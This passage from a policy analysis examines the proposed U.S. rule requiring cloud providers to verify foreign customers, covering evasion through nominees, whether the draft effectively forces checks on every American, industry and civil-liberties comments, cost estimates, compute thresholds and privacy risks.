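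Physical inspections can fail for the same reason. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. The machines, serial numbers and witness all supported one another, but the people being inspected had supplied all of them.

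A provider therefore gains more from evidence that someone other than the customer would have to falsify. If a small Texas company orders 95 servers, a second American payment card tells the provider almost nothing new, but calling one of the company's supposed clients might help. For customers of that size, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. This is realistic only because few customers are that large.

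### The six customers again

The table runs the earlier six examples through the procedure, assuming that everyone except the Texan answers truthfully.

| Customer | What the provider sees | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. citizen in Berlin | Claims citizenship, but the other signals are German | Asks for a U.S. passport | Correctly treated as a U.S. person, after a document check |
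| Chinese citizen studying in Ohio | Claims to be in Ohio; has a Chinese card and an Ohio connection | Looks for better evidence of location, or verifies the student as foreign | Account opens either way |
| Delaware company with an owner in Singapore | American card and registration, but a foreign owner on the form | Verifies the company and the owner | Correctly treated as foreign |
| Delaware company run from Toronto | No 25 percent owner, but a foreign chief executive on the form | Verifies the company and the chief executive | Correctly treated as foreign |
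| Irish subsidiary of a Shenzhen company | Irish registration and a parent in Shenzhen | Verifies it as foreign; under the headquarters test, also counts its computing toward the threshold | Correct under both tests |
| Texan who opens an account for someone abroad | Says nobody else will use the account, and every signal is American | Opens the account unchecked | Wrong |

The student's simplest option is to accept being treated as foreign and show a Chinese passport. The proposal doesn't require this of someone in Ohio, but it is quicker than proving their location. The student also won't need another identity check if they spend a summer in Chengdu.

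The results for both Delaware companies depend on honest answers, since only logins from Singapore or Toronto might expose a false one.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

A provider can't count the evaders it misses, but it can watch for indirect signs:

- Staff clear nearly every flagged customer, which suggests that the signal is useless or that they aren't really checking.
- Abuse complaints and police requests mostly concern accounts that the provider classified as American.
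- Many customers who declared a U.S. location start logging in from abroad within weeks.
- Accounts stay in restricted status long after the provider should have decided.
- Customers who failed verification return under new names with the same card or device.
- Honest customers give up during the step-up check, or wait weeks for someone to correct a mistake.

The provider could also check a random sample of the accounts it had left unchecked. With the assumed figures above, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 14 honest foreign customers, enough for a rough estimate of how often the procedure misclassifies them. It would have only about a 14 percent chance of including an evader. If it included an evader with a willing nominee, the nominee would probably pass the check.

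### Records that show the provider acted reasonably

The proposal would require a provider to keep certain records about foreign customers, including the documents it relied on, the results of its checks and how it resolved discrepancies. The provider would also have to send the department a yearly certification covering how often it couldn't verify a customer and what it did each time. For each foreign account that remained unverified, the provider would give the opening date, its plan for completing the check and the date it would shut the account if the check failed. It would also explain how it stops people who fail verification from opening new accounts.

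The department could request the written procedures, which the provider would have to produce within ten calendar days. It could also ask for an audit. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties, though the Bureau of Industry and Security expected that unintentional violations would more likely lead to civil penalties.

Wrongly classifying a customer as American is harder to defend, because the provider never verified that customer. For each account it leaves unverified, the provider should keep the customer's dated answers, the signals it saw, the version of the procedure it applied and the reason for its decision. It should also keep the tests behind its general choices, such as ignoring VPNs when other signals suggest the customer is American. If the Texan's account later turns up in an investigation, those records can show that nothing looked wrong when the account was opened.

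Keeping all this information about American customers creates a privacy risk. The department asked whether providers should have to securely delete data on accounts that only U.S. persons own and use. A provider could reduce the risk by recording that it saw a valid U.S. passport on a particular date, then deleting the scan.

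## Whether a foreign-only duty becomes a check on everyone

A provider that follows this procedure collects answers and payment details from Americans to comply with a law about foreigners. Several groups that commented on the 2024 proposal expected a much heavier burden. They told the Commerce Department that providers could identify foreign customers only by verifying everyone.

"Everyone gets checked" can mean three different things:

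- The provider asks every customer whether they are foreign.
- The provider examines the data it already holds on every customer, such as the card's issuing country.
- Every customer has to show documents.

A provider can't exempt Americans until it has some idea who they are, so it can hardly avoid questioning every customer and examining the data already on file. Neither step demands much of an honest individual, but the questions would affect American companies more. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and cloud companies, says that providers rarely if ever ask who owns a business customer, and that many customers consider this information commercially sensitive.

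Documents are a bigger imposition, so the dispute over the 2024 proposal is mostly about whether Americans would have to produce them.

### How the draft releases American customers

Two provisions of the draft exempt U.S. customers from the rule, using different verbs. Section 7.302(d)(1), in the text AGORA reproduces, requires a provider to have procedures to determine whether each potential customer and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons. If the provider "determines" that they are, the rule does not apply to the account. Section 7.302(d)(2)(iv) frees the account from further regulation if the provider "verifies" that they are, using the procedures in the three preceding paragraphs. Those procedures, which are the ones for foreign customers, cover documents, non-documentary methods and extra checks on companies.

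On a strict reading, then, a provider must verify an American's identity before it can exempt them from verification. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reads the draft this way, arguing that a provider must verify every potential customer and every owner to be certain of complying. The diligence requirement gives this reading some support because it concerns the "true identity" of people who claim to be U.S. persons, not just their nationality.

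Under a more lenient reading of "determines," a provider that has good reason to think a customer is American has made its determination, and the paragraph about verifying U.S. status gives another option to providers that want more certainty. The draft requires only "reasonable" diligence, and the procedures are supposed to be "risk-based," meaning that they fit the provider's products, customers and ways of opening accounts. A host selling $5 servers could therefore do less than a company renting out thousands of GPUs. Even for foreign customers, the draft requires only a reasonable belief about who they are.

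The preamble, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the draft, mostly favors the lenient reading. In a passage on prospective U.S. customers, the bureau wrote that providers would not have to verify customers whose accounts are opened by or on behalf of a U.S. person, unless the account gains a foreign owner or someone resells it to a foreign person. That passage would have almost no effect under the strict reading.

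On data collection, though, the preamble applies the minimum list of names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses to "all prospective customers," while the rule itself requires the list only for foreign ones. The bureau also asked whether to require email or payment verification for every prospective customer. That would be a universal check, but a light one that many customers already go through.

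Even under the strict reading, not everyone would have to show documents, because a provider may use non-documentary methods to verify U.S. status. Documents would be needed mainly from people with few credit or telephone records, such as recent arrivals.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, concluded instead that the draft encourages or effectively requires providers to demand documents. It looked at the documents that U.S. employers examine when hiring and found that only a passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate prove U.S.-person status.

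CDT described a U.S. person as, generally, a citizen or permanent resident, but the draft also counts anyone located in the United States. A provider can find evidence of a customer's location in address, telephone and connection records. CDT is right that a provider wanting proof of citizenship would have to ask for one of a few documents, but it wouldn't need that proof for most customers in the country.

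The lenient reading better fits the draft's rule and preamble taken together. Relying on it would still be risky for a provider, because a preamble doesn't bind a court the way a rule does, and the draft never describes a check that would be enough.

### Why a cautious provider might verify everyone anyway

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition is more persuasive on incentives. It puts the civil penalty at up to $250,000 per violation and points out that the draft doesn't establish when a provider may rely on a customer's answer, even for a service with very little computing power. It expects companies that can afford it to protect themselves by checking customers more than they need to, and smaller ones to live with the legal uncertainty.

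A rough calculation supports this. In the earlier example, 90 evaders were among 578,090 customers whom the provider hadn't checked. Checking documents for all of those customers, at the estimated average of $5.60 each, would cost about $3.2 million, or about as much as 13 fines of $250,000. If the provider expected the government to discover more than 13 of the 90 evaders and impose the full penalty each time, it would save money by checking everyone, unless too many customers left in protest.

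The government would probably not seek the maximum penalty from a provider that had made a reasonable effort. But a provider has to guess how officials will judge its effort after an attack, when the missed signal may look obvious. A safe harbor would affect what providers do more than any rewording of "determines" or "verifies." If the department listed a few combinations of evidence sufficient for a low-risk account, as the VAT rules do for a customer's country, providers would have much less reason to ask Americans for passports.

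The department has a legal reason to make the lenient reading explicit. The coalition argues that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and that a rule forcing providers to verify purely domestic customers therefore exceeds the department's authority. The department could reply that providers have to look at a customer to find out whether there is a foreign interest. That reply is fairly convincing if providers only have to add a question to a form, but less so if they have to collect a passport scan from every small U.S. business.

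### What commenters told the department

The bureau reported general support in 2021 for verifying all prospective customers. That support seems to have come partly from people with aims other than stopping foreign hackers. The bureau also noted that many commenters wanted law enforcement to regain access to data held by the companies that register domain names. One commenter, the Motion Picture Association, argued for covering web hosting and domain registration, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. A film studio trying to find out who runs a pirate website has little reason to care about the operator's nationality, so a universal check is more useful to it than a foreign-only one.

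The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the goal of the 2021 executive order but warned that the order fell short of it and would hurt American cloud companies in Europe (Voci, 2021).

By April 2024, when comments on the actual draft were due, industry was arguing against identity checks of either kind. BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, wrote that providers would in practice have to take steps to verify all their customers to tell which were foreign. It expected that employees would have to evaluate documents in many languages and search for the owners of every customer, however large or well known. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and ten other groups argued in a joint letter that attackers were unlikely to give their real details and that the checks would take resources from more effective measures.

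Many of these filings cite a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. The committee concluded that verifying foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse of U.S. infrastructure. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the committee also predicted that the market in stolen and fake identities would grow to meet attackers' demand. But the committee had not seen any rigorous study comparing ways of telling domestic abusers from foreign ones, so its conclusion is an expert judgment.

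The filings also overlap, since the coalition and the Chamber both sent their own comments and signed the joint letter. All of these groups represent companies that would bear the costs, and the strict reading makes the proposal look most expensive. They may still be right about the text, but several filings that repeat the same reading aren't much stronger evidence than one.

Civil liberties groups objected for different reasons. CDT worried about copies of Americans' documents, especially those of journalists, dissidents and frequent business travelers. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warned that governments would demand the stored data and attackers would try to steal it. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) added a concern about free speech.

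In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology criticized the distinction between foreign and domestic customers. It expected attackers to recruit American "strawman" subscribers or to invent American identities and sign up from a U.S. IP address. Both methods could evade the extra scrutiny and leave the government with a false sense of security. The institute also thought that treating foreign customers differently would look bad for U.S. companies abroad. A universal check would only partly answer these objections to a foreign-only duty. It would end the difference in treatment and catch some invented identities, but a willing strawman would still pass.

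### Whom the official cost estimate counts

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would affect 25 to 1,837 firms and cost them a total of about $271,000 to $172 million a year. The low figure is based on a core group of cloud providers, while the high figure adds every telecommunications reseller in the country. The bureau acknowledged that most of those resellers probably don't resell cloud services.

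The estimate almost certainly leaves out the cost of confirming that American customers are American. Its main input is the number of new accounts "subject to the proposed rule," which the department puts at 100 to 1,000 per firm per year. Accounts that belong entirely to U.S. persons are not subject to the rule once the provider has classified them, and no other line covers the time needed to classify them. However, one passage on record-keeping refers to collecting information from "each customer," so the department may have been inconsistent.

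The estimate also has no line for going back through existing customers, although the preamble applies the data collection to them.

The missing cost depends on how far the provider goes. Take the provider with 600,000 domestic customers from the earlier example:

| What it requires of domestic customers | Document checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from the 5 percent with a foreign signal | 30,000 | $168,000 |
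| Documents from everyone, mostly automated ($5.60 each) | 600,000 | $3.4 million |
| Twenty minutes of staff time for everyone ($39 each) | 600,000 | $23.4 million |

All three amounts in the table exceed the bureau's high estimate for checking accounts, which is $38,940 per firm per year. However, a provider with 600,000 domestic customers is also much larger than the firms the bureau had in mind.

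The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's figures are too high in places. It cites a 2022 survey of banks in which one identity review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Most of those banks did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had at least 500 people doing them, which works out to at most about eight reviews per person per month. Those are slow investigations of complicated clients and are very different from checking a student who wants one server.

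The coalition is more convincing on the cost of getting started. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to build the system. The department allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, for developing a program and included nothing for rebuilding the sign-up process. The coalition also suggests that the category that includes web hosting, with more than 17,000 firms, better represents the companies the rule would cover than telecommunications resellers do. Many of those firms probably don't rent out the kind of computing the rule covers, so the real number is likely between the totals for the two categories.

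### Whether other targeted duties spread to everyone

The term "customer identification program" comes from banking law, which Mayer Brown (2024) used as background to the cloud proposal. U.S. banks identify all their customers, and nationality affects only which identifier they collect. A U.S. person gives a taxpayer number, while a foreigner may give that, a passport number, or the number of certain other government documents. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress wanted every customer identified from the start, so this is not a case of a foreign-only duty spreading to everyone. Customers gain less by falsely claiming to be American than they would under a foreign-only duty, because the bank verifies Americans too.

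The U.S. Chamber of Commerce rejects the comparison with banks in Voci (2024), arguing that banks have worldwide identification standards and cloud providers have none. A customer who dislikes a U.S. bank's questions will face similar ones at a bank in London, but foreign cloud providers generally don't verify identities.

**Hiring.** Since 1986, U.S. law has prohibited employers from knowingly hiring people who aren't allowed to work in the country. The ban covers only those workers, but employers must examine documents from every new employee, including citizens. Congress worried that employers would otherwise question only people who looked or sounded foreign. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that about 8 percent of employers were applying the checks only to people with a foreign appearance or accent, despite the rule. The law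 lets employees choose which of the acceptable documents to show, so that employers can't demand more from immigrants.

A cloud provider has less opportunity to discriminate in this way, because software handles most sign-ups and no one hears the customer's accent. The stakes are also lower than in hiring, where someone turned away loses a job, because showing a passport to rent a server takes only a few minutes. But a provider that treated names or browser languages as signs that a customer is foreign would discriminate in the same way.

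Age checks are the closest parallel. A Texas law that the Supreme Court upheld in June 2025 requires certain websites with sexual material to keep out minors by making every visitor prove that they are an adult. The duty spread to everyone because minors gain by claiming to be adults, and a box marked "I am over 18" stops almost no one. A foreign attacker has the same reason to tick "I am a U.S. person."

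Australia shows that this kind of duty doesn't have to mean checking everyone's documents. Since December 2025, large social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The regulator told platforms that they didn't need to put every user through an age check if they already had good evidence of age. Someone who opened an account in 2009, for example, is clearly old enough. Most users could therefore carry on without showing anything. The outcome differs from Texas partly because the laws differ and partly because a social network may have years of information about a user, while a website often has none about a visitor. Cloud providers likewise know little about new customers but more about those who have paid from the same U.S. bank account for ten years.

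India's cybersecurity agency issued directions in April 2022 that require data centers, cloud providers and VPN companies to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, along with each customer's ownership and reason for using the service. They must keep these records for at least five years. China has long required real-name registration for many online services, and its cloud companies require it of customers who rent servers in mainland China. Both countries cover domestic customers deliberately, so neither is an example of a foreign-only duty that expanded to everyone.

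India does offer evidence about lost business. Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from the country in 2022 rather than keep the records, but the large American cloud providers stayed. VPN companies mainly sell privacy, so their reaction is a poor guide to what ordinary cloud providers or their customers would do.

Some AI companies have added identity checks without a law requiring them. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations for a representative's government ID before they could use certain advanced models through its API. The check applied to Americans and foreigners alike, but only if they wanted those models. In 2026, OpenAI also introduced software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Adults it mistakes for minors can correct the error with a selfie or an ID, so most adults never have to prove their age.

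These companies limited their checks according to what the customer wanted to do or how doubtful the customer's status looked. Cloud providers seem to have done less. Google Cloud similarly asks for a photo ID after suspicious activity, but there is little sign that the largest U.S. clouds began asking every customer for documents in 2025 or 2026.

### Limiting checks by computing power

A compute threshold limits verification to customers who rent more than a set amount of computing. Below the threshold, a provider wouldn't need to know whether a customer was foreign, so small American customers wouldn't even be asked.

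BSA suggested one for the duty to report foreign customers' AI training. The report would be necessary only if the customer had access to 10²⁶ operations of training compute, a figure from the 2023 executive order. That is an enormous amount. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of the maximum:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

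A customer would need roughly 32,500 H100s for 90 days, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Very few customers spend that much, so a provider could investigate each of them thoroughly.

BSA acknowledged that the threshold would be both too broad and too narrow. Providers can't always tell whether a customer is training a model or using the machines for something else, and a smaller model can still be powerful. Nearly all individuals and small businesses fall below even the much lower threshold in the November 2026 rule, about 758 H100s.

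Thresholds suit worries about AI training much better than worries about hacking, since any reasonable threshold would exempt a hacker's one cheap server. The department decided against excluding small *providers* because it thought unregulated access through even a small company could endanger the whole network, but it could still use a threshold for accounts. The draft lets the Secretary of Commerce exempt a "specific type of Account," which might cover small servers that can't send email or scan other networks.

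The Chamber of Commerce proposed limiting the duty by country instead. Providers would verify only customers from "countries of concern," or at least skip those from allies such as NATO members. The headquarters test in the November 2026 rule is similar. A limit by country would greatly reduce the number of customers who have to show documents, but the provider would still have to classify everyone to find the customers from China. It would also give evaders more identities to choose from, since someone in Shanghai who now has to pass as American could pass as French or Canadian instead.

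### Watching behavior instead of identity

The proposal's exemption would let a provider avoid identity verification by running an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program that the Secretary had approved. The provider would list red flags for malicious activity, check its accounts for them, and respond by questioning the customer, restricting payment methods, closing the account or calling the police.

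Industry liked this part of the draft best. CCIA and its co-signers wanted the department to emphasize it over identity checks, and the Institute for Security and Technology wanted it to become the default. Microsoft asked the department to cut "burdensome and ineffective" data collection, according to Friedman (2024) in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*.

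Behavior is harder to fake than nationality. A server that starts guessing passwords on thousands of other machines looks the same whether its customer is in the United States or China. The monitoring that the exemption relies on therefore also covers American attackers and foreign attackers who use American nominees, whom the foreign-only duty would miss. But it examines data about every account, whereas the foreign-only duty might lead to document checks for everyone. Providers already do much of this monitoring.

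The exemption, as drafted, has practical problems. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition points out that a provider can detect one category of red flag, suspicious identity evidence, only if it collects identity evidence. The draft also sets no deadline for the department's decision and lets the department withdraw an exemption at any time. A provider could spend a year building a deterrence program, lose the exemption and not have the identification program it would then need. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested pausing the deadline for identity checks while a provider made a good-faith attempt to qualify for the exemption. BSA suggested granting the exemption automatically to providers with recognized security certifications.

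The exemption also wouldn't completely remove the need to know who is foreign. It doesn't cover the duty to report foreign customers' AI training, if that duty survives the revocation of the order behind it, and it doesn't lift the "special measures" that could bar customers from a particular country. It also gives up part of what the government wanted, which was a record that would still show who had rented a server after the attacker had left it. Some commenters in 2021 opposed any exemption for that reason.

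With step-up checks, a provider asks for documents only when a customer's details are foreign, missing or contradictory. This option falls between monitoring and universal verification and best matches the lenient reading. Australia's age limit works in much the same way. Step-up checks miss customers whose false details are consistent, and they put more of the burden on immigrants and Americans abroad. A provider can reduce that burden by accepting several kinds of proof and not repeating the check every time the customer travels.

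### What universal document checks would cost customers

The most direct harm is to privacy. Americans would have to give a cloud company the same documents as foreigners to show that the rule doesn't cover them. CDT expected many providers to keep copies of Americans' documents in case of an audit, and it asked the department to require providers to destroy them promptly. That should be feasible, since the draft accepts a description of a document in place of a copy even for foreign customers.

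Stored copies of identity documents are sometimes stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached an outside company that handled its customer support, and that the breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of those users had sent the photographs to appeal a decision about their age. The number was limited because Discord had asked only some of its users for ID. If a cloud provider kept copies of documents from all 600,000 of its domestic customers, one breach could expose nearly nine times as many people.

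BSA wanted to cut the time that foreign customers' records are kept after an account closes from two years to 90 days. That would reduce the amount of data at risk, but an investigator who discovered an intrusion six months after the account closed might find the records gone.

Some Americans would fail the check. The best product in the government's own test rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users. At that rate, checking all 600,000 domestic customers would initially reject about 63,000 of them, while checking only the 5 percent who show a foreign signal would reject about 3,150. A provider that insisted on proof of citizenship would turn away many more, because about half of Americans have no valid passport.

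Foreign dissidents and others living under repressive governments may have good reason not to put their names on a server. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raises their case, but even a foreign-only duty would require them to identify themselves. A universal check would extend that requirement to Americans with similar reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist hosting documents from a source. Digital Chamber (2024), a blockchain trade association, also warned that small decentralized cloud services may have no direct relationship with their customers and so no practical way to check them.

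BSA, the Chamber and the technology policy think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), all warned that identity checks would make U.S. providers less competitive. Foreign customers are the most likely to switch to a foreign provider, and a foreign-only duty affects them as much as a universal check would. Extending the check to everyone adds the risk that some Americans will rent a server in Germany or Finland instead. How many would do so is unknown and probably depends on how long the check takes.

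In return, a universal check would remove the advantage of pretending to be American. An attacker with a VPN and an invented Denver address would have to produce a convincing document, and some would fail. Customers who use willing nominees would still get through, as would attackers who never open an account. The Chamber notes that sophisticated groups increasingly break into existing accounts with stolen passwords, and a verified American's account is as useful to them as any other.
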